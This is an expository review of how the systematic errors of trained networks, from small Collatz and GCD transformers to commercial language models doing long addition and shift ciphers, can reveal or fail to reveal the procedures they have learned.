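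The explanation did not hold in base 1000. By epoch 400, the network was giving 18 different answers to pairs with GCD 1, all of them wrong and none given more than 13% of the time. By epoch 740 it had learned 95 of the first 100 GCDs, but it still got only 43% of pairs with GCD 1 right. Since these make up 61% of random pairs, its accuracy on random pairs could not have been much above 60%, far below that of the base-420 network that had learned 38 GCDs.

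### Squarefree numbers: predicting without computing

In *Studying number theory with deep learning*, Lowry-Duda (2025) applied Charton's design to the task of deciding whether a number is squarefree, meaning that no square larger than 1 divides it. For example, 30 is squarefree but 12 is not, because 4 divides it. The obvious method is to factor the number, and no known method is much better. About 61% of numbers are squarefree, so a network that always answers "squarefree" is right about 61% of the time.

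Lowry-Duda gave the network each number as a list of remainders after division by each of the first 100 primes, from 2 to 541, rather than as digits. These remainders don't directly show whether a number is divisible by the square of a prime. For example, the remainder after division by 2 shows whether a number is even, but not whether it is divisible by 4. The network still got 70.64% of new numbers right.

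The remainders in principle determine the number, so the network might have been reconstructing it. Lowry-Duda's follow-up experiments gave evidence against this. Networks trained on the same inputs to find the remainder after division by 4 did poorly. Networks given the remainders for the second hundred primes, which also determine the number, did no better than chance at spotting squarefree numbers, but a network given only the remainders for 2 and 3 reached 70.1% accuracy.

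This is because 81% of odd numbers are squarefree, but only 41% of even numbers are. Answering "squarefree" for every odd number and "not squarefree" for every even one is right 70.3% of the time. Lowry-Duda concludes that looking for a method of computing the function was misleading, because the network was only predicting it.

Matching the overall accuracy does not prove that the network followed this exact rule. The odd-even rule would recognise 76% of the numbers with a square factor and 67% of the squarefree ones. The network in Lowry-Duda's table of results recognised 59% and 78% respectively. Even numbers with no other small prime factor may account for the difference. About half of them are squarefree, so a network can label them either way with almost no effect on its accuracy.

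Lowry-Duda also tried the Möbius function, which is 0 for numbers with a square factor greater than 1 and otherwise 1 or −1, depending on whether the number of prime factors is even or odd. The networks found many of the zeros by the same shortcut and otherwise guessed 1 or −1. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026) analyzes a simplified model of training theoretically and similarly concludes that a network may learn to detect squarefree numbers better than chance, but not the sign.

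### Unfamiliar inputs and the best constant guess

The base-31 GCD network answers 1 to nearly everything, which is the best guess for someone who can't see the question. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that networks often drift towards this kind of guess when an input is unlike anything in their training data. This contradicts the common view that networks behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs.

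The best constant guess is the single output that does best, on average, over the training set. For a network that sorts images into categories, it is the share of training images in each category. For one that estimates people's ages from photographs, it is the average age, with a wide margin of uncertainty. Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets of images and text, then tested them on blurred faces, sketches of objects, reviews by new customers and other inputs that differed from the training data to varying degrees. The outputs moved closer to the best constant guess as the inputs differed more from the training data.

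They also found a likely cause. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by learned weights and adds learned constants. The weights respond strongly to patterns common in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns poorly, so its signal weakens from layer to layer until the constants largely determine the output. When Kang and colleagues removed the signal at a late layer, the constants alone produced something close to the best constant guess.

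This can make a network fail safely. Kang and colleagues trained a network that could name one of ten categories or abstain. It earned 1 point for a right answer, lost 4 for a wrong one and got 0 for abstaining, and it learned to predict the points for each option. Naming any given category without seeing the image earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average, so the best constant guess gives abstaining the highest score. The network abstained more often as they added noise to the images. An ordinary classifier, trained only to name the right category, almost never abstained.

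An error of this kind is easy to predict, but we can learn little from it about how the network works out its answers. If a network gives the same age for every badly blurred face, we can infer the average age in the training photographs from that number, but not how the network judges a clear face.

One exception is more informative because it may show how the network estimates age. When Kang and colleagues added random specks to the faces instead of blurring them, the estimates moved away from the average, toward older ages. They suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. They did not test this, but further experiments could. Images altered to fool a network were another exception, and pushed the outputs further from the best constant guess.

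### Matrices: failures that are roughly right

In the matrix experiments, the wrong answers are close to right and the failures are easy to identify, but no rule predicts the exact wrong numbers.

A matrix is a grid of numbers that describes a way of stretching and turning space. If the grid is symmetric about its diagonal, the matrix only stretches or flips space along a set of perpendicular directions, called its eigenvectors. The amounts of stretching are its eigenvalues, and finding both is called diagonalisation. Charton (2022), in *What is my math transformer doing?*, trained a transformer to diagonalise 5 × 5 matrices and tested it on 50,000 new ones, allowing an error of 5%.

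The network was right on 92.0% of the matrices, but its eigenvalues were within 1% of the correct ones in 99.9% of cases. Its eigenvectors should each have length 1, and in 98.9% of cases all their lengths were within 1% of that. Weaker networks showed the same pattern. One trained on 6 × 6 matrices was right only 43% of the time, yet its eigenvalues were within 1% in 99.6% of cases.

Most of the failures came from the angles between the vectors. At least one of the angles Charton checked was more than 0.03 radians (1.7 degrees) away from a right angle in 90% of failures, but in only 0.5% of successes.

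The condition number combines these angles into a single measure. It is the most a matrix stretches any vector divided by the least. A matrix made of perpendicular vectors of length 1 doesn't change the length of any vector, so its condition number is 1. Charton used a threshold of 1.045, which is about the condition number of two vectors of length 1 that are 2.5 degrees away from a right angle. Predicting success below this threshold and failure above it was correct 99.3% of the time and caught 96.7% of the failures. Always predicting success would have been correct 92.0% of the time.

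This is a good test for wrong answers, but it predicts less than the GCD rules do. It checks the network's output for a property that every correct answer must have, so it cannot predict which matrices the network will get wrong or what answers it will give.

Charton could predict failures for a related task, matrix inversion. The inverse of a matrix undoes its effect, so multiplying the two gives the identity matrix, which has no effect. Charton counted an answer as right if its product with the original matrix was within 5% of the identity. By this measure the network was right on 89.0% of matrices. But 98.2% of its answers were within 5% of the true inverse, so most of the wrong answers were close to the true inverse but did not work as inverses.

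A matrix that stretches by 100 in one direction and by 1 in another has an inverse that multiplies by 0.01 in the first direction and by 1 in the second. If a network writes 0.03 instead of 0.01, its answer differs from the true inverse by only about 2% overall. But multiplying that answer by the original matrix gives 3 in the first direction instead of 1.

This matrix has a condition number of 100, and small errors matter more as the condition number grows. The matrices that the network inverted correctly had an average condition number of 15.8, compared with 640.5 for the others. A rule that predicts success whenever the input's condition number is below 62 was correct 98.0% of the time, and it doesn't require running the network. Always predicting success would have been correct 89.0% of the time.

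Charton takes these results as evidence that such networks stay "roughly right" instead of producing absurd answers. The figures support that for matrices like those in the training set. They are much weaker evidence of how the networks compute their answers, because any method with limited precision would fail on the same matrices.

### Scattered errors in a one-bit memory task

The clearest counterexample comes from a much simpler task. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to remember a single bit, 0 or 1. The input is a series of instructions (write, ignore or read), each followed by a bit. After a read, the network must give the bit that followed the most recent write. For "write 1, ignore 0, ignore 0, read", the answer is 1.

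Each sequence had 256 instructions, and in training about 80% of them were "ignore". Liu and colleagues tested the networks on similar sequences and on two less familiar sets. In the sparse set, 98% of the instructions were "ignore", so the network often had to remember a bit for a long time. In the dense set, only 10% were "ignore", so the bit changed often. Each of these two sets contained about 350,000 reads.

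On sequences like those in training, nearly all the networks made no errors in 26,508 reads. On the unfamiliar sets, they were mostly right but made scattered errors. The error rate varied greatly between networks that differed only in the random seed used in training, and it rose and fell during a single training run. Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers and found changes to the design and training that cut the rate by a factor of 10 or even 100, but none reliably removed the errors.

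The task's difficulty does not explain the errors. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer with only two layers can do the task perfectly. They also trained a small LSTM, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward. With a twentieth of the training data, it made no errors on the unfamiliar sequences in any of 100 runs.

Adding sparse and dense sequences to the training data worked best for the transformers. Error rates fell sharply, and 6 of 25 runs made no errors on any of the tests. Further training could therefore remove the errors only if it included these rare sequences, and even then it didn't do so reliably.

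When a read fails, the wrong answer is easy to predict because there are only two possible bits. It is hard to predict which reads will fail. The networks failed when the last write was far away, but also on dense sequences, where the last write is usually close. A limit on how far back the network looks would explain only the first kind of failure. When Liu and colleagues sorted one network's errors by distance from the last write, the errors were spread over many distances.

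They also looked for causes in the attention step, which sets how much information each position takes from every earlier one. These shares add up to 1 and are calculated from scores that measure how relevant each position is. If the scores are limited in size, no single position can dominate a long sequence. With 512 positions and scores between −3 and 3, the most relevant position gets a share of at most 44%. This spreading need not cause an error, because a network can learn to make the irrelevant positions contribute nothing. In other cases the attention focused sharply on the wrong position. In one long sequence it settled on the correct write instruction at first, then drifted to recent instructions that carried no useful information.

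These mechanisms are plausible, but none gives a rule for predicting which reads will fail. Liu and colleagues call the errors unpredictable. They suspect that similar lapses explain some of the reasoning errors of large language models, but they did not test this.

A later paper, *PaTH Attention* (2025), lists the one-bit memory task among those that are still difficult for standard transformers. It suggests that a common way of encoding position may partly explain the difficulty, because it reflects the distance between two tokens but not the content between them. The proposed replacement depends on the tokens in between, and transformers that use it do better on tasks that require tracking a changing state.

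## From an error pattern to a learned procedure: when the inference holds

The wrong answers of the Collatz and GCD networks follow rules. To get from there to a claim about how the networks work, we need an argument with four steps:

1. The network's wrong answers match a stated rule.
2. Guessing would rarely produce such a match.
3. So the network computes something like the rule.
4. So it has learned the right algorithm and misjudged one setting.

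The Collatz results leave almost no doubt that the network's wrong answers match those the proposed procedure would give, and that guessing can't explain the match. It is less certain that the network learned that procedure, because a different one might give the same wrong answers.

### Why the power-of-two errors are not guesses

For each power-of-two error, the rule specifies one exact number. If that number has twelve digits, someone who knows the first six and guesses the other six at random has a one-in-a-million chance of getting it right.

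When the rule predicts a power-of-two error, the base-27 network gives the predicted number 99% of the time. Each such answer is about a million times more probable if the network follows the rule than if it guesses (0.99 divided by 0.000001). Someone who initially thought the rule was a billion times less likely than guessing would, after two such answers, have to consider it about a thousand times more likely (10^6 × 10^6 / 10^9). The network gave about 21,600 such answers. Some of the numbers have fewer than twelve digits and are easier to guess, but even guesses that were right one time in 10,000 would produce only about three matches in the network's 28,600 errors.

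Charton and Narayanan found the rule by looking at the errors, but they had very little room to fit it to the data. For base 27 the rule needs only four small numbers, the most halvings the network can handle for each number of up-steps. These limits come from the questions the network gets right, so the wrong answers are a fair test of them. The same kind of rule works in other odd bases, such as base 9, where the limits for one to five up-steps are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1.

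This calculation compares the rule only with guessing. Any other procedure that gives the same wrong numbers has equally strong support.

### One template or separate formulas

Once we fill in the loop lengths, the Collatz formula becomes a simple fraction: (3n + 1)/4 for one up-step and one halving, (3n + 1)/16 for one up-step and three halvings, and (9n + 5)/8 for two up-steps and one halving.

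A network could therefore make power-of-two errors in two ways. It might have a general template that works for any k and k', and some way of choosing them from the input. Or it might have learned a separate fraction for each class of inputs, and use one of those fractions by default for inputs outside the classes it has learned. For the input 149, a template set to one up-step and three halvings gives 28 instead of 7, and so does the fraction (3n + 1)/16. This error comes from a wrong loop length only in the network with the template, because the other network doesn't use loop lengths.

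The two possibilities should look different when a network learns a new class, such as the inputs with one up-step and two halvings. If the network uses a template, it only has to recognise these inputs, and its answers should then be right straight away. If it learns separate fractions, it also has to learn (3n + 1)/8, so there should be a period when it treats these inputs differently from the rest but still gets the arithmetic wrong.

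Charton and Narayanan saw accuracy on each new class jump from almost nothing to almost perfect, "as if the model already knew the general template". This only weakly favours the template. They tested each network once every 300,000 training examples. One odd number in eight has one up-step and two halvings, so the network saw about 37,500 examples of that class between tests. That may have been enough to learn the new fraction, since it is half of (3n + 1)/4, which the network could already compute.

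A few of the hard errors also fit a template. The base-26 network never correctly answered an input with more than six up-steps, yet some of its errors match the formula with seven or eight. So it sometimes used loop lengths that it had never used correctly in the test. We would expect this if a template existed and the network was still learning when to use each setting. But these are only 5% of the hard errors, and a half-learned fraction for seven up-steps could explain most of them.

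Charton and Narayanan also write that their networks "do not learn a general algorithm, valid for all inputs", and describe what the networks learn as a collection of functions. This can be true even if the networks use a template, because the two claims concern different parts of the task. The template would do the arithmetic once the loop lengths are known, but the networks lack a general way of finding those lengths, since each network handles only a limited set of binary endings.

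The evidence for that limited set is strong because it predicts both the right answers and the wrong ones. It is still unclear whether the different classes share the same arithmetic. Either way, saying that the networks "learned the algorithm" overstates the evidence. The errors don't indicate that the networks run loops, and a network with correct formulas for a limited set of loop lengths would make the same mistakes.

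The case for a shared formula is even weaker for the GCD networks, because each of their classes has a single answer that a network could simply store.

### Shortcuts also produce systematic errors

A shortcut is a rule that works on most training examples but is not the intended rule. Its errors can be as regular as those of a correct procedure with a wrong setting. The standard demonstration is *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), which studied networks that read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second.

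They suspected that the networks output "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence appeared in the first. This shortcut gives the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", but it wrongly gives "yes" when the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge". The training data did little to correct the shortcut, since 2,158 examples supported it and only 261 contradicted it.

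McCoy and colleagues then built a test called HANS around this shortcut and two narrower versions of it. In one, the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first, and in the other it is a complete grammatical unit of the first. For each of the three, they wrote five sentence patterns where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 pairs from each pattern. They chose nouns and verbs that go together in any combination, so a network could not succeed by judging which sentences sounded plausible.

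The four networks tested, including BERT, one of the best language models of the time, all scored well on the ordinary test. On HANS, they were almost always right where the shortcut works, but where it fails their accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

A single answer on HANS is much weaker evidence than a single Collatz error. There are only two possible answers, so a yes is at most twice as probable under the shortcut as under random guessing. Ten yeses in a row are up to about a thousand times as probable under the shortcut, and HANS has thousands of pairs. A network that always answered yes would fit these results equally well, but it could not have scored well on the ordinary test.

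The errors match a rule, guessing does not explain them, and the networks probably use something like the rule. But the rule ignores word order, and no single wrong setting would turn a correct way of reading the sentences into one that does. The errors are therefore structured but are not principled failures, and the last step of the argument fails.

The shortcut doesn't fully explain BERT's errors either. BERT was never right when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, but it was right 39% of the time on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". The shortcut predicts that the second sentence follows from the first in both cases.

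An error pattern may also appear in one trained network but not in others of the same design. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT 100 times on the same sentence pairs. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test, but from 0% to 66.2% on simple swaps of subject and object. The Collatz networks were much more alike, since networks in different bases followed the same kind of rule.

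Charton and Narayanan say that their networks do not rely on shortcuts. This is convincing for the arithmetic, because a rough statistical rule would not produce exact multiples of twelve-digit numbers. It is less clear for the choice of loop lengths, because the base-27 network uses the most common pair for each binary ending, which works for most inputs but is not the intended rule.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

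A network can also do very well on its training task without learning the procedure we would expect. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions captured more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

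Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between a planet and its sun as F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r², where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. If the network had used this law to predict orbits, it should have needed little extra training to predict the force. Vafa and colleagues trained it further on 1% of the true forces along orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

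Vafa and colleagues then trained the network to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and applied it to five new samples. For each sample, a computer program searched for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. It found five different formulas, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not involve distance. When they repeated the exercise with a comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and positions, the program found Newton's law every time.

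Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it uses a different law for each sample. The results are better evidence that the network does not use Newton's law than that it uses five other laws, because the search program will find some formula for almost any set of numbers.

A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), suggests that part of the problem was how the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other. The follow-up found that it had learned this only roughly. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues instead trained similar networks on plain coordinates. Networks that could use 100 earlier positions represented the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly in their internal activity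 and the force less well, while the reverse was true of networks that could use only two.

Both kinds of network can predict orbits, and the one that fits ellipses is more accurate over long stretches. Accurate predictions of ordinary orbits do not help to tell the two apart. Liu and colleagues speculate that the ellipse-fitting network would do worse on motion unlike anything in its training data. If so, its errors on such motion would help to distinguish it from the other.

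Vafa and colleagues found more informative errors in the board game Othello. They trained networks on lists of moves until the networks predicted mostly legal ones, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The networks often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. This match could be luck if only a square or two was wrong. But in a separate test on small new tasks, networks also gave more similar answers for two different boards if the boards allowed the same moves. The networks seem to track what they need to predict a legal move rather than the whole board.

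### Different procedures with the same answers

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small networks on addition that wraps around after 59, as hours wrap around after 12 on a clock (8 + 6 = 2). They focused on networks that place the numbers around a circle and described two procedures for adding those numbers.

The Clock procedure adds the angles of the two numbers. The Pizza procedure finds the point halfway between them and works out which slice of the circle it lies in. This works because all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. But the midpoint of two opposite numbers is the centre, whatever their sum. On an ordinary clock, 1 + 7 = 8 and 2 + 8 = 10, yet both pairs have the same midpoint.

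Despite this weakness, both kinds of network got every answer right, so there were no errors to compare. Each network places the numbers on several circles in different orders, so two numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

Zhong and colleagues therefore created errors by removing all but one of the circles. The Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got nothing right when the two numbers differed by certain amounts. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

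The two procedures also give different scores to each possible answer. If a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer and w is the angle between consecutive numbers on the circle, the scores are:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is zero when a and b are opposite. With one circle left, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, and the Clock formula accounted for 75%. If only the Clock formula had been tested, 75% might have looked like reasonable support for the wrong procedure.

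Other researchers now dispute that these are two different procedures. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared hundreds of networks and re-examined the two that Zhong and colleagues had published. They found that both designs combine the inputs in nearly the same way, which is the way expected of Pizza, and argue that the Clock procedure does not arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), by some of the same researchers, describes both as versions of a single, more abstract procedure. In that procedure, each group of units narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the groups together single out one.

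The two networks make different errors after circles are removed, so they differ in some way, and the difference in errors still needs an explanation. Whether they use the same procedure depends partly on how detailed our description is. The same is true of a Collatz template and a set of closely related fractions.

### Telling procedures apart by their errors

Errors are better evidence of which procedure a network has learned when the possible procedures fail in different ways. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to give the order of three or five objects after each of 100 successive shuffles.

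They found two procedures. In one, the network combines neighbouring shuffles into pairs, the pairs into fours, and so on. In the other, it first works out the parity of the arrangement, meaning whether reaching that arrangement from the starting order takes an even or odd number of swaps. This rules out half of the possible arrangements, and the network then works out which of the rest is right.

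Both kinds of network were accurate up to a certain number of shuffles, after which accuracy dropped steeply. In the networks that start with parity, accuracy on parity stayed above 98% for more shuffles than accuracy on the full order did. In the others, both fell below 98% at the same number of shuffles.

We can check whether a wrong answer has the right parity. With three objects, if the right order is BCA, two of the five wrong orders (ABC and CAB) have the same parity as BCA, and the other three (ACB, BAC and CBA) do not. A wrong order picked at random would therefore have the right parity 40% of the time. If a network's wrong answers have the right parity much more often than that, the network has probably computed the parity separately.

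The difference also showed up early in training. Networks that started with parity learned it for whole sequences before they learned the full order. Li and colleagues could therefore sort later networks by their accuracy on parity and full order after 10,000 training steps, without looking inside them. In the networks they did look inside, the internal measurements also fell into two groups. But they caution that such signs are "necessary, but not sufficient", and that the real mechanism is probably more complicated than either description.

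### Better tests for the Collatz networks

These studies suggest several ways to test the Collatz explanation further. The simplest is to predict new errors, as McCoy and colleagues did when they wrote down the shortcuts and then built examples where those shortcuts would fail. For n = 100,004,091,221, the correct calculation is one up-step followed by twenty halvings, which gives 143,057. If the base-27 network stops after three halvings, it should answer 18,750,767,104. Only about one odd number in two million needs these loop lengths, so the original test of 100,000 numbers probably contained none, but researchers can construct as many as they like.

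A correct prediction would show that the rule extends to very long loops, but not whether the network uses a template or separate fractions, because both give the same number. To tell them apart, researchers could train the network without any input that has both two up-steps and two halvings, but let it learn each in other combinations. They could then add the missing inputs and test the network every few hundred examples. If the network uses a template, it should need far fewer examples than it needed for other classes, and should make few arithmetic errors while learning. Charton and Narayanan did not run this experiment.

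Researchers can also change something that should matter if the explanation is right, and see whether the errors change to match. Li and colleagues did this by training networks to predict only parity before training them on the full task. Networks that would usually learn the other procedure instead learned the one that starts with parity.

In the Collatz task, a similar change could show why the base-27 network stops at three halvings after one up-step. Three may be the largest number it has learned so far, as Charton and Narayanan describe it, or the network may favor three because that is the most common number of halvings for inputs whose binary form ends in 0101. The present errors fit both explanations. Researchers could alter the training data so that four halvings are more common than three for that ending. If the network follows frequency, its answer to 149 should change from 28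 to 14. If it learns shorter loops first regardless of frequency, a network at the same stage should still answer 28. The change might have to be small, because odd-base networks learned almost nothing when Charton and Narayanan altered the frequencies of the up-steps.

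## Reading the wrong answers of large language models

Researchers can test an explanation of a small network's errors by retraining the network on altered data. They can't do this with the language models that companies sell, and they usually can't see what happens inside them either, so they can only ask questions and study the answers. This works best when each question has one right answer and a known procedure for finding it, as with long addition, simple ciphers and short computer programs.

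### Adding numbers of up to 100 digits

In *AI-rithmetic*, a Google study, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on long addition. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they generated 100 pairs of random numbers of that length and asked each model for only the sum, for a total of 10,000 sums per model. They also tested a version of one of these models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, that could write and run programs.

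Without that ability, all the models became less accurate as the numbers grew longer, and most already got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits. The marking was lenient, since a reply counted as right if any number in it was the correct sum. Most errors were of two kinds.

In a digit-shift error, the model misaligns the two numbers it is adding. The sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011, but if the first number moves one place to the left, the sum becomes 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as a digit-shift error if its first six digits matched the sum for any shift of up to ten places in either direction, so any answer beginning 567900 would count here. With 20 possible shifts and about a million possible six-digit beginnings, a random number would match about 0.002% of the time.

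A model that copied the start of one number and got the rest wrong could also pass this test, because a shift of seven or more places leaves the first six digits of that number almost unchanged. But most of the shifts were much smaller, usually one or three places.

In long addition, a column that adds up to 10 or more carries a 1 to the column on its left. A close carry error involves a column whose total only just reaches 10 or only just falls short. People add from right to left, so they know about each carry before they need it, but a language model writes the answer from left to right and has to account for a carry before it has written any of the digits to the right.

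In 10 + 19 = 29, the units column adds up to 9, so nothing carries, and an answer in the thirties would be a close carry error. In 11 + 19 = 30, the units column adds up to 10, so a 1 carries, and an answer in the twenties would be a close carry error. The sum 199 + 199 = 398 has no close carries, because its units column adds up to 18 and its middle column, with the carried 1, to 19. To classify an answer, Bie and colleagues found the first wrong digit from the left and checked whether it was off by 1 in the direction a close carry error would produce.

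They did not give a chance baseline for close carry errors, but we can estimate one. About a fifth of columns add up to 9 or 10. If a model wrote random wrong digits in random places, its first wrong digit would count as a close carry error about 2% of the time. If it made carrying mistakes equally often in every column, about 20% of them would be close carry errors. In the models' answers, close carry errors were much more common than any other combination of a wrong digit and a column total.

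| Model | Errors of the two kinds | Digits per token | Most common digit shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 | no consistent direction |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 | 1 place |

Claude Opus 4.1 made mostly close carry errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 made mostly digit-shift errors. Across all the models, only 543 answers passed both tests, while 8,081 passed just the digit-shift test and 9,347 passed just the close carry test. More than a third of GPT-5's errors and nearly half of Gemma's fit neither pattern. Some models often wrote answers that were far too long, occasionally by thousands of digits.

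These percentages are based on less of each wrong answer than the ones for the Collatz networks, where the rule for power-of-two errors gives the whole wrong number. Because the models tended to make further mistakes as they went on, the digit-shift test checks only six digits of an answer that may have 80. The close carry test checks only the first wrong digit. A digit-shift error therefore begins as a principled failure, a correct addition with one wrong setting, but the later digits may not fit that explanation.

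Newer models have replaced all six and may have very different error rates. The version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run programs stayed close to full accuracy at every length. It went wrong when it didn't run a program or when it miscopied a program's result, so we can learn little from its errors about how the model adds.

### Digit shifts and tokens

GPT-5 was more accurate on long numbers when their length was a multiple of three, probably because of how its tokenizer splits numbers into tokens. The tokenizer cuts a number into groups of three digits, starting from the left. If the length isn't a multiple of three, the leftover digits form a shorter token at the end. So 123456789 becomes 123, 456 and 789, but 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78.

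Bie and colleagues found the same three-digit rhythm in the digit-shift errors of GPT-4o, which splits numbers the same way, and of Claude Opus 4.1. The token count that Anthropic reports for a text goes up by one for every three digits, which suggests that Claude also splits numbers this way. The Gemini and Gemma models take each digit as a separate token, and their errors had no such rhythm.

The size of the shift also fits this explanation. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 usually shifted a number by three places and the Gemini and Gemma models by one, which in each case is the length of one token. Like the Collatz networks' errors that involve half the base, these errors depend on how the number is written as well as on the procedure for adding.

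Changing the input also provides some evidence. Bie and colleagues cite earlier work in which Singh and Strouse used separators to make GPT-4's groups of three digits start from the right, as commas do in ordinary writing, and its accuracy improved. But the models with single-digit tokens made more digit-shift errors overall than those with three-digit tokens, perhaps because they have three times as many tokens to keep aligned. The models also differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish how much the tokens matter.

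### Close carries that fail independently

Bie and colleagues proposed a simple description of the close carry errors, in which a model gets each close carry wrong with the same probability p, independently of the others. The model then gets a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 5%, it gets 81% of sums right when they have 4 close carries (typical of 20-digit numbers) and 36% when they have 20 (typical of 100-digit numbers).

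To test this, they selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, most of them about 75 digits long, and left out answers with other kinds of error. They set p to match each model's overall error rate, so agreement with that rate would not be evidence. Instead, they checked where the first error came. If close carries fail independently, the probability that the first i are right and the next one is wrong is p(1 − p)^i. With p at 5%, the first error comes at the first close carry in 5% of answers and at the fifteenth in 2.4%.

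The models' first errors often followed this distribution closely, and Gemma's followed it best. Several models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry, near the right-hand end of the number.

This makes the errors more like slips than bugs. A pupil who believed that 9 carries would go wrong at every column that came to 9. The models got most such columns right and then failed at one. We can therefore predict that the first wrong digit will probably be next to a column that comes to 9 or 10, and that it will be off by 1, but we can't predict which of the 15 close carries will fail.

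The test compared different columns in different sums, so it doesn't show that the failures vary randomly from one attempt to the next. A model might fail at the same column every time it is given the same sum, because of some feature of the nearby digits that nobody has identified. To find out, researchers would have to repeat each sum many times.

### Wrong decodings that drift towards likelier text

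Wrong numbers are all about equally plausible, but some wrong answers in language are much more likely than others as text, which gives a model another way to go wrong.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) studied this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". To decode a message, we move every letter back by the same number of places, whether or not the message makes sense. But with a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages that were ordinary sentences and 13% of those that were jumbled words.

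McCoy and colleagues then predicted specific wrong answers. They took ordinary sentences and replaced one word in each with a similar word that was grammatical but unlikely, as in "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" They expected the models to write the likelier word, and GPT-4 wrote "own" in this sentence. It also wrote that names were "changed", rather than "chanted", for security reasons. Both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 wrote the likelier word more often than the correct one.

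This is good evidence because the prediction came first and was exact. Only one of the 75 ways to change one letter of "owl" gives "own". The errors are structured, but they are not principled failures, since a wrong shift would have changed the rest of the sentence too.

For less common shifts, the wrong answers had little to do with the message. GPT-4's answers, right and wrong together, were on average 3.4 single-letter changes away from the correct text for a shift of 13, but 68.4 away for a shift of 10. Many of its answers for a shift of 10 were well-known sentences. One began "To be or not to be", although the message was about a university professor who had founded a newspaper.

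Charton and Narayanan would call these errors hallucinations, because the output is unrelated to the right answer. They are still partly predictable, since we can expect a familiar sentence even though we can't say which one. McCoy and colleagues explain that the less a model has learned about how the answer depends on the question, the more its output depends on which texts are common in general. The networks that fell back on the best constant guess for unfamiliar images behaved similarly.

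Other wrong answers contained words that seemed to come from the instructions. When the message was "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time", GPT-4 wrote about a decryption and a programming language. General likelihood can't explain this error, because "decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision", but the prompt might, because it was about decoding a cipher.

GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages whose letters had been shifted by 1, 76% of those shifted by 3 and 2% of those shifted by 2. It scored above 3% only on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are the most common on the web. A general procedure for moving letters back would work about as well for 2 as for 3, so GPT-4 was probably not using one when it had to answer directly.

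McCoy, Yao and colleagues (*When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, 2024) repeated some of the tests on an early version of o1, an OpenAI model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It did much better, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. They did not examine the wrong answers, so we can't tell whether o1 still tended to replace the correct words with more likely ones. *CipherBank* (2025) sorted the errors of o1 and other models by type and found that all of them often got names wrong on two harder ciphers. This would fit the same explanation, because a name is hard to guess from the words around it.

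### The right procedure with the wrong shift

The closest parallel in a large language model to the Collatz errors also comes from ciphers. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4 decode seven-letter words and write out each decoded letter before giving the whole word. They could then work out which shift GPT-4 had used for each letter.

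Because the alphabet has 26 letters, we can undo a shift of 20 by going back 20 places or forward 6. A shift of 20 turns C into W, and both routes lead from W back to C. Someone who remembers the 6 but goes back instead of forward gets Q.

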